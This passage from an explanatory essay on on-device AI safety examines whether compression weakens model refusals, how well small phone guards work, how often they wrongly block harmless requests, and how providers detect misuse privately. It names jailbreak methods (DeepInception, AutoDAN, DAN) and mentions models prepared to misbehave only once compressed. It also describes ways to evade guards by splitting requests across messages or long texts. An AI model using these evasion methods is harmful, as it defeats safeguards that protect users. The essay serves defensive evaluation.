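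Sealed hardware can also fail. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that researchers broke the protections of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips in 2025 with equipment costing less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machines. Anyone who obtained a chip maker's signing keys could also forge the fingerprints that phones rely on, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). To guard against attacks, Apple inspects its own servers during manufacture and requires proof from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive parts in Google's data centres. These measures make an attack much harder, but users still have to trust the chip makers.

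### Spotting misuse without keeping records

A sealed server can check a single request as well as any other server. According to the essay on private AI clouds, Meta already runs a guard inside sealed hardware to check the message summaries its AI writes for WhatsApp users.

An attack spread over many requests is much harder to spot. If the server deletes each request and receives a new anonymous credential with the next one, 300 attempts by one person look the same as one attempt each by 300 people. Google limits each device's use of the service through a separate server that hands out anonymous tokens. That server can slow down an attacker, but it gets no information about which requests the guard blocked. When Apple's system issues credentials, it passes along 8 bits of information for detecting fraud, enough for 256 values. Apple has not disclosed what the values mean.

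Google also collects anonymous statistics from its sealed servers. If these included the guard's verdicts, Google could detect a sudden rise in one type of prompt injection without anyone reading the emails. It could then update the guard, but it would not know whom to suspend.

Gloria Z suggests sending flagged requests to a second sealed system that decides what to do about them, so that no employee has to read them. OpenAI has described a different plan for a future encrypted version of ChatGPT, in which software would look for problems and pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. The essay on private AI clouds argues that such an exception would probably grow, since a provider that can read messages matching certain criteria can later widen the criteria. It proposes that sealed systems publish verifiable counts of how often the exception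 is used. These counts would reveal a large expansion, but probably not a few targeted searches.

### What escalation gives away

Critics can object that a cascade singles out users. If a phone contacts the cloud guard only about suspicious requests, the contact itself reveals that a request looked suspicious, even if nobody can read the text.

In the example, however, only 20 of the 515 escalated requests are harmful. Escalation is therefore very weak evidence against anyone, since it raises the probability that a request is harmful only from 1 percent to about 4 percent. At 50 requests a day, the average person's phone would escalate two or three, so a single escalation would not stand out.

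A pattern of escalations could reveal more. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a journalist who studies extremist groups would probably trigger the cloud guard far more often than other people. A relay and anonymous credentials keep the provider from linking those requests to a person, but an employer or network operator can still notice how often a phone contacts the service. Gloria Z warns that the timing and volume of encrypted traffic can help identify users.

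The random sample for measuring the local guard's mistakes would also prevent an observer from telling which requests the phone had flagged. With 471 unsuspicious requests mixed in, about 2 percent of the requests sent to the cloud would be harmful, but the cloud guard would have almost twice as much to check.

People may also not want their phone to send certain text anywhere. A provider can let them opt out of escalation in checks for prompt injection and scams, as Google does with its cloud check for messages, but not in checks meant to stop the users themselves.

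## Whether compressing a model weakens its refusals

Refusal training needs no extra memory, so it matters most on cheap devices that cannot hold a second model. Those devices also need the most heavily compressed main model. If compression removes that model's refusals, they need a separate guard model that they don't have the memory to hold.

In some published tests, compressed models refused harmful requests less often than their originals, with drops of more than 60 percentage points in the worst cases. In other tests, compressed models became more cautious. Several of the largest drops come from experiments that lacked a proper comparison. Better-controlled experiments found that some compressed copies refused much less often while others showed no loss, sometimes when the copies came from the same original model.

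### How compression changes the weights

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. At 4 bits there are 16. Software commonly divides the weights into groups of 64 and spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The 16 allowed values are then 0.05 apart, and the software stores a whole number for each weight:

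stored number = (weight − smallest weight) ÷ step, rounded

A weight of 0.12 becomes the number 8, which the phone later turns back into −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A weight of 0.02 comes back as 0, and one of 0.23 comes back as 0.25. The error is at most half a step, or 0.025. With 8 bits, there are 256 allowed values and the largest error is about 0.0015.

The model multiplies its weights by activations and adds up the results, so rounding errors can cancel or accumulate. If the activations for these three weights are all 1, the correct sum is 0.37 and the rounded weights give 0.35. If the third activation is −1, the correct sum is −0.09 and the rounded weights give −0.15, an error three times as large. The same rounding can therefore affect some prompts much more than others.

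Methods differ in how they choose the rounded values. Two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to find values that preserve the model's behaviour on that text. Q4_K_M, a format in the popular program llama.cpp, uses a different scheme. All three use between 4 and 5 bits per weight, but each produces a different pattern of errors.

Pruning removes weights altogether. The simplest method sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, so the 0.02 in the example would be among the first removed. Other methods remove the weights that contribute least to predicting ordinary text, or delete whole attention heads or layers.

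### Why refusals might go first

General ability shows over a whole answer, so one badly chosen word rarely ruins it, but a refusal depends on much less. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier findings that whether a model refuses is mostly settled in the first few tokens of its reply and depends largely on a single direction in its activations, meaning one particular weighted sum of them. An error that changes the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure" can therefore change the rest of the reply.

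Compression methods also aim to preserve ordinary text. Huang and colleagues argue that refusals are a tiny part of what a model learns, so a pruning method may treat the weights behind them as unimportant and remove them, leaving a model that still writes fluently. They did not test a pruned model. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024), which they cite in this argument, reports that pruning increased resistance to jailbreaks.

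In a later article from the same group, *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously that compression may weaken a security property, preserve it or sometimes improve it. This fits the mechanism better. If small errors can change a close decision about whether to refuse, they can make the model refuse as well as answer.

### Ten prompts and six models

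Huang and colleagues tested their argument by giving ten harmful prompts to six small models at full precision (normally 16 bits per weight) and again at 4 bits. They conclude that quantisation weakens the models' safeguards, but their tables do not show this.

The six models together refused 47 of 60 prompts before compression and 48 after. Out of ten prompts each, Qwen 2.5 still refused ten, Gemma 4 nine and Llama 3.2 eight. Refusals rose from two to three for Phi-3.5-mini and from nine to ten for IBM's Granite 4.1, and fell from nine to eight for Gemma 2. The Llama model was a 4-bit version in both tables, which explains why it took up 2.10 GB each time, so only the other five models can be compared before and after compression.

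Where a model's refusals changed, they changed by only one prompt out of ten. Ten prompts are far too few to measure a refusal rate, since a model that refuses nine of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that compression weakens refusals. The drop in general ability was small but clearer, at 0.9 to 4.1 points on a standard knowledge test in the five models that changed.

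Phi-3.5-mini refused only two prompts before quantisation and three afterwards, yet Huang and colleagues cite it as an example of quantisation disabling a model's safeguards. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the model's weakness to its design.

### Compressed models without their originals

Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, tested seven compressed models on phones before adding their own guard. On 50 plainly worded harmful requests, InternLM-2.5 gave an unsafe response to 90 percent, RedPajama to 88 percent and Phi-2 to 86 percent. Gemma did so for 24 percent, Phi-3.5 for 4 percent, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 for 2 percent each. The models ranked similarly on a second set of 120 requests.

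Nakka and colleagues attribute the worst results to quantisation, but they ran none of the models at full precision. All seven went through the same compression software and four still refused most requests, so something else must explain at least part of the difference between the models.

The obvious possible explanation is that the three worst models were never trained to refuse, in which case compression had no refusals to remove. Nakka and colleagues do not say whether the models had refusal training. Their figures are a good reason not to put those three models on a phone without a guard, but they do not show how compression affected the models.

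### Comparisons with the original model

*Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong and colleagues (2024), is an early study of compressed versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Later work often cites it for the claim that compression makes models less safe. Nakka and colleagues emphasise its finding that models compressed to fewer bits were less resistant to adversarial prompts. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) concludes from it that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserves or even improves a model's trustworthiness.

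Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported much larger effects in *Q-resafe* (ICML 2025). They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct to 8 and 4 bits with four methods, then tested the compressed models on harmful requests. Before compression, Llama complied with 0.3 percent of the requests and Gemma with 9.2 percent. After compression to 4 bits, Llama's rate ranged from 16.9 to 85.3 percent.

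Rounding alone does not explain most of this increase. The AWQ test changed the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and changing them can get past refusals even without compression. The uncompressed Llama complied with 25.1 percent of requests under the same settings. The other three methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, train the model further while compressing it, and further training can also damage refusals without compression. The table compares Llama's 4-bit results with the full-precision model's results under the same conditions, where Chen and colleagues report both.

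| Method | Extra training | Complied, 4 bits | Complied, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | none | 42.4 percent | 25.1 percent |
| AQLM | harmless examples | 18.5 percent | no data |
| LLM-QAT | harmless examples | 16.9 percent | no data |
| QLoRA | harmless examples | 42.3 percent | no data |
| AQLM | 10 harmful examples | 77.4 percent | 50.0 percent |
| LLM-QAT | 10 harmful examples | 71.2 percent | 50.0 percent |
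| QLoRA | 10 harmful examples | 85.3 percent | 50.0 percent |

In a fair comparison, AWQ raised compliance by 4.5 to 17 points across six sampling settings. For Gemma, the increase was 6 to 8 points. Training the uncompressed Llama on ten harmful examples raised its compliance from 0.3 to 50 percent, and compression added another 21 to 35 points. With 100 harmful examples, the uncompressed model reached 80 percent and compression made less difference. Training on harmless examples is the most realistic case for a phone maker, but the effect of that training can't be separated from the effect of rounding because the results include no full-precision model trained on the same examples.

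The AWQ result is also odd because Llama's compliance in the same test still rose by 14 points at 8 bits, where the steps between allowed values are 17 times smaller than at 4 bits. If rounding errors were the main cause, 8 bits should have done much less harm. As expected, going below 4 bits did more damage. The QLoRA version trained on harmless examples complied with 42 percent of requests at 4 bits, 67 percent at 3 and 82 percent at 2.

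### Repairing a compressed model

The repair method in *Q-resafe* uses the original model as a teacher. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and the compressed model, then label the original's answer as the better one and the compressed model's as the worse one. They train the compressed model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from comparisons. For each pair it reduces

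loss = −log σ(β × (gain for the better answer − gain for the worse answer))

The gain for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability before the repair. The constant β sets how strongly the training reacts to the difference in gains, and σ is the same function as in Anthropic's probes. The loss falls as the model favours the original model's answers more.

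To protect the model's other abilities, the method changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It scores each one by

importance = |weight × effect on the loss of a small change in that weight|

By default it updates the top-scoring 60 percent of weights, and it repeats the scoring during training because the ranking changes. On Llama trained with harmless examples, this cut compliance with harmful requests to 1.8 percent and took 1.2 hours of graphics-card time. Updating only the top 20 percent took half an hour but left compliance at 13.9 percent. Updating every weight cut compliance to 1.6 percent but took 2.1 hours, so the selection mainly saves time.

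The maker can do this work once, before shipping the model, and the phone needs no extra memory for it. The version for AWQ does need extra memory, because it skips the training and keeps the important weights at 16 bits. It brought compliance back to 25.0 percent, about the same as the original model's 25.1 percent. But if it also covers 60 percent of the weights, the average across all weights is 11.2 bits, and a model with 7 billion weights needs nearly 10 GB instead of 3.5 GB.

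*Q-realign* (2026) uses quantisation to restore refusals that a model has lost through further training. It adjusts the rounding settings in each layer so that the activations separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly. This took less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card. If the method works broadly, a maker could restore refusals while quantising the model, which it has to do anyway.

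### Same number of bits, different results

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to 7 billion weights. In seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of answer quality stayed about the same or improved. Refusals fell most in the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. In the Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, they fell by 23 and 21 points. Refusals changed by less than 3 points in the Q4_K_M versions of all six models, which also use roughly 4 bits per weight.

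The quality measure, which compares an answer with a reference text, rose by more than 8 points in the two worst cases. Rounding is very unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the score probably rose for some reason other than better quality. This strengthens Kadadekar's main argument that developers cannot skip the safety test on a compressed model because its quality scores are good. The tests did not include harmless requests that sound harmful, so they do not show whether the models lost the ability to recognize harmful requests or became more likely to answer any request.

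In that test, Phi-2's refusal rate fell 55 percentage points after compression with GPTQ, so the original model must have refused at least 55 percent of the harmful requests. The compressed Phi-2 that Nakka and colleagues ran on phones refused only 14 percent. Compression may therefore partly explain that low rate, although the two studies used different prompts and software.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7 percent of 300 harmful requests at full precision, 19.0 percent with a simple 4-bit method and 11.0 percent with AWQ. Both differences from full precision could be due to chance. With the simple method, compliance rose more in a test of deceptive requests, from 43 to 54 percent, and successful answers to ordinary, harmless requests fell from 66 to 58 percent.

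With Qwen3-1.7B, the simple method raised the share of harmful requests that the model supposedly fulfilled from 57 to 78 percent. But 42 percent of the model's replies were incoherent, compared with 3 percent before. When asked for an insult, it repeated a phrase about "insinuating" over and over. Its score on a programming test fell from 41 to 9 percent, so its general ability had fallen sharply along with its refusals. A scoring system that counts every failure to refuse as harmful help would make such a model look more dangerous than it is.

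### Rounding compared with random errors

Kaya came closest to isolating the effect of rounding. The study tested three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, before and after 4-bit quantisation. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the model continued complying. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

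| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already started | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. The size of the rise is uncertain because an AI model scored the answers and missed some harmful ones. When Kaya labelled a sample by hand, the estimated rise was 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33 points.

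Llama's apparent improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which rose from 9.5 to 15.2 percent. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. The compressed model seems to have become more sensitive to the style itself, to the detriment of some people with legitimate questions.

To test whether any errors of this size would have the same effect, Kaya made six more versions of each of the two models that had changed. Some had the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and others had random errors of the same overall size. On average, these versions differed from the originals by only +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the sign of every real error moved the estimates in the opposite direction, and doubling the errors made the changes larger. The results therefore depended on the specific pattern of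 errors, much as in the example with three weights.

This helps explain why studies disagree. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights fell by over 20 points with both AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and a drop of about 5 points in compliance with GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts and applied these methods with different software, which can produce different errors. They agree on Q4_K_M, which made no significant difference in either model Kaya tried it on. That makes it a reasonable first choice, but Kaya found nothing that predicts which compressed versions will refuse more or less often than the original.

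Someone can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once it is compressed.

### The test that would settle the matter

A conclusive test would run the same models before and after compression, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and with any extra training applied to both versions. The prompts would need to include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful. Without the harmless ones, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. People would have to check a sample of the verdicts on the answers and count incoherent answers separately.

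It would also need many prompts. Even at 8 bits, Kaya found that the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of individual prompts without a significant change in the overall rate. At 4 bits it changed on up to about 18 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, a paired test needs roughly

number of prompts = 8 × share of verdicts that change ÷ (change in the overall rate)²

If 18 percent of verdicts change, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 580 prompts, and a 1-point shift about 14,400. Kaya's study was therefore large enough to find moderate changes but not small ones. It covered only three models and left out companies' own compression methods, so it provides little evidence about the models that phone makers build into their devices.

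Those companies have both versions of their models and could run the test themselves. Kadadekar's study used around 35 hours of graphics-card time to generate about 48,600 answers to safety prompts. At that speed, running 14,400 prompts through both versions of a model would take about 21 hours.

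## Whether a guard small enough for a phone is good enough

A phone maker may want a separate guard because nobody can predict whether a compressed model will still refuse harmful requests. The guard has to fit into the memory the main model leaves free and still let harmless requests through. Developers of small guards have published far more about the harm their guards catch than about the harmless requests they block.

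Meta made an early attempt at a guard for phones in 2024 with Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. Its engineers removed parts of an existing guard with over a billion weights and stored each remaining weight in 4 bits. They also cut the list of tokens it could write from about 128,000 to 20, since a guard only has to write a verdict and the code for a type of harm. The resulting model was 440 MB. On an ordinary Android phone's CPU, it took up to 2.5 seconds to begin its verdict, which is a long time to wait before every answer.

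### A classifier with 15 million weights

LiteLMGuard, built by Nakka and colleagues, is far smaller. It uses ELECTRA, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it. Its 15 million weights take up 60 MB at 32 bits each, so it would fit on almost any phone. The guard checks only the user's prompt, and the app shows a refusal if the guard classifies it as one the main model should not answer.

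To train LiteLMGuard, the researchers took a list of 61 specific kinds of harm. For each kind, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not, 2,440 in total. The guard therefore learned GPT-4o's boundary between the two rather than a phone maker's policy.

The average delay ranged from 105 to 157 milliseconds across three phones and six sets of prompts, although single checks on Google's Pixel 8 took up to about 480. The oldest phone, Samsung's S21 from 2021, was the fastest in four of the six tests, so this guard doesn't need a recent chip. Long jailbreak prompts took no longer to check than one-sentence requests, probably because the software pads or cuts every prompt to the same length. If so, the guard would miss a harmful request placed after the cut.

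With LiteLMGuard, the three models that had answered more than 80 percent of plainly worded harmful requests answered 2.5 to 12 percent. Against DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in a story within a story, no model gave an unsafe answer. AutoDAN, which automatically searches for wording that gets past refusals, still succeeded in up to 18 percent of attempts. A model that already refuses well gains much less. Llama 3.2 answered 3 of 120 plainly worded harmful requests without the guard and 1 with it.

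Nakka and colleagues also compared LiteLMGuard with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, which they say have at least 7 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each guard blocked in two test sets.

| Guard | Plain requests | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 88 and 97 | 100 and 100 | 94 and 84 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100 and 96 | 96 and 87 | 68 and 77 |
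| ShieldGemma | 96 and 85 | 100 and 100 | 98 and 100 |

LiteLMGuard's advertised "filtering accuracy" of 94 percent is the average of the six figures in its row. All the prompts behind it were harmful, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, and the figure doesn't measure over-refusal. The perfect score against DeepInception is also hard to interpret, because the test contained no harmless stories.

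The only evidence on over-refusal comes from an earlier test on prompts that GPT-4o wrote. LiteLMGuard had a false positive rate of 2.92 percent and a false negative rate of 1.61 percent, but the paper doesn't define which class is "positive". The percentages fit a test of 488 prompts, with 4 errors among 248 positive prompts and 7 among 240 negative ones. If "positive" means answerable, as the name of the task suggests, the guard blocked 4 of 248 harmless prompts, or 1.6 percent. If it means harmful, the guard blocked 7 of 240 harmless prompts, or 2.9 percent. The test prompts came from the same source as the training data, and real users' prompts would probably be harder to classify.

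### A guard folded into the main model

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, propose doing without a second model on the phone. They work for Qualcomm, whose chips would run the resulting system.

Before a language model processes a prompt, it replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each list has 3,072 numbers in the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. A soft prompt is a series of such lists whose numbers are set directly by training, so it isn't limited to the lists that belong to real tokens, as an ordinary instruction such as "refuse dangerous requests" is. The researchers put 100 of these trained lists in front of every user's prompt. For this model, the 100 lists contain about 307,000 numbers, or 0.6 MB at 16 bits each, and the model's own weights don't change.

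The soft prompt is trained using the main model and a guard, Llama Guard 3-1B, together as the teacher. The main model answers each of 10,000 prompts, and the guard estimates the probability that the answer is safe. Training then adjusts the soft prompt so that the main model on its own gives the same answer when the guard would have allowed it, and a fixed refusal when the guard would have blocked it. Nobody has to label the prompts, because the guard's estimate serves as the label.

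The researchers tried two ways of measuring how far the model with the soft prompt is from its teacher. One is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities the two systems give to every possible reply. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they have no replies in common. At a distance of 0.05, their rates of safe replies could differ by at most 5 percentage points. Since nobody can add up every possible reply, training maximises a substitute:

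*s* × min(0, log(P(answer) ÷ *s*)) + (1 − *s*) × min(0, log(P(refusal) ÷ (1 − *s*)))

P is a probability that the model assigns when given the soft prompt. If the guard is 90 percent sure that an answer is safe, the second half of the formula rewards raising the probability of a refusal only up to 10 percent.

The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(teacher's probability ÷ model's probability) over the teacher's replies. It heavily penalises a model that gives a very low probability to any reply the teacher is likely to make, and it has no built-in point at which the reward for refusing stops.

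Both measures come with a mathematical guarantee that a small distance means similar safety. In practice the guarantee is weak. When replies are long, the substitute formula cannot show that the distance is small, because even a perfect copy of the teacher is extremely unlikely to give any particular 200-word answer.

Alfarra and colleagues compared soft prompts with LoRA, which adds pairs of small trainable matrices inside a model's layers, and with a steering vector, which adds one learned list of numbers to the activations of a single layer. Soft prompts gave the largest safety gains at all seven training speeds tested, sometimes beating LoRA by more than 20 points. Steering made the 1-billion-weight Llama slightly safer and the 3-billion-weight one less safe. The researchers limited LoRA to about as many trained numbers as the soft prompt, so a larger LoRA might do better.

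The measured safety gain depends on which model judges the replies. Llama Guard 3-8B rated 71 percent of the smaller Llama's replies to 400 harmful requests as safe, and 99 percent once a separate guard screened them. The paper reports a 20 percent gain from soft prompts for Gemma 2 and the larger Llama. But Llama Guard 3-8B is closely related to the guard used in training. IBM's Granite Guardian already rated 92 percent of the smaller Llama's original replies as safe, and the soft prompt raised that to 98 percent. Against a jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", the soft prompt raised the larger Llama's share of safe replies from 37 to 77 percent.

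The soft prompt adds 9 to 10 percent to the computing needed per token. By the same measure, a separate guard adds 39 percent to the larger Llama and 114 percent to the smaller one, so the paper's claim that a guard doubles the computing is true only of very small main models. On a phone, the guard's figures exaggerate the extra time, because a guard mostly reads text rather than generating it. Memory is the better argument for soft prompts, which need less than 1 percent more, compared with 30 to 100 percent more for the guard.

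The results on over-refusal are in the appendix. Of 2,000 prompts that counted as safe, the larger Llama refused 27 percent on its own, 36 percent with either the separate guard or the soft prompt trained on total variation distance, and 85 percent with the soft prompt trained on KL divergence.

The main text nevertheless recommends both versions as the best balance of safety and usefulness, based on tests on a phone with a recent Qualcomm chip. The KL version scored 67.7 on a test of following instructions, close to the original model's 68.9, but 45.1 on a test of school mathematics, where the original scored 52.5. Neither test contains many questions that sound dangerous, so the scores don't show whether a model refuses most of them. One of the paper's examples of success is a refusal to explain how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago, a question that a historian or journalist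 could reasonably ask.

Tindall's *Soft Prompts for On-Device Content Moderation* describes Qualcomm's demonstration of the method on a mobile device in December 2025. The paper's phone tests measured usefulness but not delay or battery use. A soft prompt produces no separate score, so even with better training, the phone would have no measure of doubt for deciding which requests to send to a larger guard in the cloud.

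### A guard with 0.8 billion weights

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller would take up 0.4 GB and the larger 2 GB. Both are built from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, check only the user's prompt, and write a short label giving a verdict and the type of harm.

The developers borrowed Anthropic's method of writing rules first and generating training examples from them. Their rules divide prompts into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that uses much of the same vocabulary. For example, asking for help choosing an accelerant for arson is paired with asking how investigators detect accelerants after a fire. A guard that reacted to the word "accelerant" alone would get one of the two wrong. The full training collection has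 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages.

Across seven public test sets, the small version of HaloGuard has an average F1 of 90.9 and the large version 92.1, where 100 is perfect. The best competing guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, has 7 billion weights and scores 87.0. The large HaloGuard has five times as many weights as the small one but scores only about one point higher. HaloGuard's training makes a bigger difference, putting the small version at least 3.9 points ahead of much bigger guards.

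Part of that lead may come from similarity between the developers' own examples and the tests. The small version's biggest leads, of 7 to 8 points, are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The developers imitated the style of both collections' training portions in their own examples, although they kept the test portions out. The lead is 2.7 points on a set from OpenAI that they do not list as a source for that style.

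The small version wrongly blocks 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and misses 9.5 percent of harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives conflicting results for the large version, with 4.7 percent blocked and 7.7 percent missed in one table, but 3.5 and 9.6 percent in another. The large version catches more harmful prompts according to the first table but only reduces false alarms according to the second. A phone maker would need to know which table is correct before deciding whether to use another 1.6 GB of memory.

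The developers argue that many of the misses are mistakes in the tests. They reviewed 1,420 disagreements between the guard and the tests and decided that 77 percent of the supposed misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label, such as "Tell me a joke about men". They judged only 3 percent of the false alarms to be labelling mistakes. After these corrections, the small version's miss rate falls to 3.1 percent. The example is convincing, but the correction is biased in the guard's favour. The developers applied their own rules and reviewed only disagreements, so they could not find mistakes that the guard and the tests had in common.

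The training data includes more than 60 ways of disguising a request, such as role play or a false claim of authority, as well as encodings that turn text into strings of letters and digits. But the report does not break down its scores by type of attack, so it is unclear which disguises still work. It also includes no tests on a phone or of a 4-bit version, so the compressed version that would fit on a phone still needs its own test.

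### One wrongly blocked request a day

An over-refusal rate of 2 percent sounds low. But someone who makes 50 harmless requests a day would have, on average,

50 × 0.02 = 1

of them blocked every day. Most people would soon look for a way to switch the guard off.

Most of the guard's interventions would also be mistakes, and for someone who never asks for anything harmful, all of them would be. Suppose a person makes 1,000 requests in 20 days, one of them harmful, and the guard catches 95 percent of harmful requests. It would block about 20 harmless requests and, most likely, the harmful one.

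The next table applies the published rates to 50 requests a day.

| Guard and test | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals per day at 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard, prompts by GPT-4o | 1.6 or 2.9 percent | 0.8 or 1.5 |
| Small HaloGuard, seven test sets | 4.3 percent | 2.2 |
| Small HaloGuard, English part of a multilingual test | 22.1 percent | 11 |
| Llama with soft prompt (total variation) | 36.1 percent | 18, including 14 without the soft prompt |
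| Anthropic's probe and classifier, real traffic | 0.05 percent, harmful requests included | one in 40 days |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Anthropic's figure comes from ordinary Claude traffic and its classifiers cover a narrower range of harm. The test sets contain many harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so a phone owner would have fewer requests blocked than the table suggests. The choice of prompts matters a great deal, as the two HaloGuard rows show: the same guard's rate for English is five times as high on one test as on the other. No published figure gives the rate for a small guard on the requests people make on their phones.

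A guard would need an over-refusal rate of about 0.07 percent to block no more than one harmless request a month. A developer can lower the rate by raising the score at which the guard blocks a request, but the guard would then miss more harm.

### Long texts, other languages and pictures

Small guards are usually trained on short prompts, but phone assistants also process long emails and documents. HaloGuard was trained on texts of up to 1,200 tokens. For longer texts, its developers suggest checking overlapping windows separately and blocking the whole text if any window seems harmful.

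With windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512, a document of 10,000 tokens needs 19 checks. If reading speed scales with model size, an iPhone 16 Pro would take about 17 seconds at the speed Tummalapalli and colleagues measured. False alarms would also add up. If each check had an independent 4.3 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.957^19 ≈ 0.57

Overlapping windows share text, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be far above 4.3 percent. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends the method mainly for background monitoring, when nobody is waiting for the result. An attacker can also spread a request over a long text so that each window looks harmless.

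Languages other than English cause a different problem. The table gives HaloGuard's results in percent.

| Languages | Small: harmless blocked | Small: harmful missed | Large: harmless blocked | Large: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
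| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

The last two rows probably cover one language each. The report's averages for the whole table are consistent with the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. The table has no row for African languages, although the guard's training covers seven of them.

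The small version would be close to unusable for Hindi and Thai speakers on prompts like these. The large version is only slightly better, so a phone with more memory would not solve the problem. The developers attribute this to limited training data in these languages and plan to add more harmless examples near the boundary with harmful ones. They also acknowledge that their guard only partly covers mixed languages such as Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English.

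Indirect requests are hard to detect for any guard that checks one prompt at a time. A user can introduce code words in one message and use them in the next, or ask for each part of a dangerous procedure separately. HaloGuard and LiteLMGuard do not check the main model's answer, so they cannot catch a harmful answer either. They also do not cover emails that contain hidden instructions. *HaloGuard 1.0* states that its guard does not validate retrieved documents, inspect an agent's tool calls or decide whether an action should go ahead.

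The published tests of all three designs use only text. A phone could extract the words from a screenshot and pass them to a text guard, but this would miss a picture that is harmful without words. A guard for pictures needs a model that can interpret them. Such a model takes more memory and would need its own tests.

### Predicting when a model will turn

A model can also start with acceptable answers and later switch to harmful ones. Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, derived a formula for when this happens in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They were concerned about models that run offline on phones, where cloud checks can't reach them. In one of their demonstrations, described in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, the old model GPT-2 gave acceptable answers to a series of questions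 when "Are vaccines bad?" came first, but worrying ones when it came last.

The formula treats the model as if it had a single attention head. The researchers take lists of numbers from the model's second-to-last layer for the prompt (*A*), typical good output (*B*) and typical bad output (*D*). They calculate *B* and *D* from six sample phrases each. They compare two lists with a dot product, written *A·B*, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The model is more likely to continue with whichever kind of output has the larger dot product with a weighted blend of the text so far.

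For a single prompt, the number of good outputs before the switch is

*n* = (*A·B* − *A·D*) × e^(*A·B*/*T*) ÷ ((*B·D* − *B·B*) × e^(*B·B*/*T*))

rounded up, where *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design. 유 (2026), in *물리학자들, 고교수학으로 AI가 ‘악마’로 돌변하는 순간 찾았다*, compares it to a bank account. The top of the fraction is the balance that the prompt provides in favour of good output, and the bottom is what each good output withdraws. With a balance of 5 and withdrawals of 2, the model switches after three good outputs. If the balance is negative from the start, it switches immediately. If good output matches itself more closely than it matches bad output, there is no withdrawal and the model can stay good.

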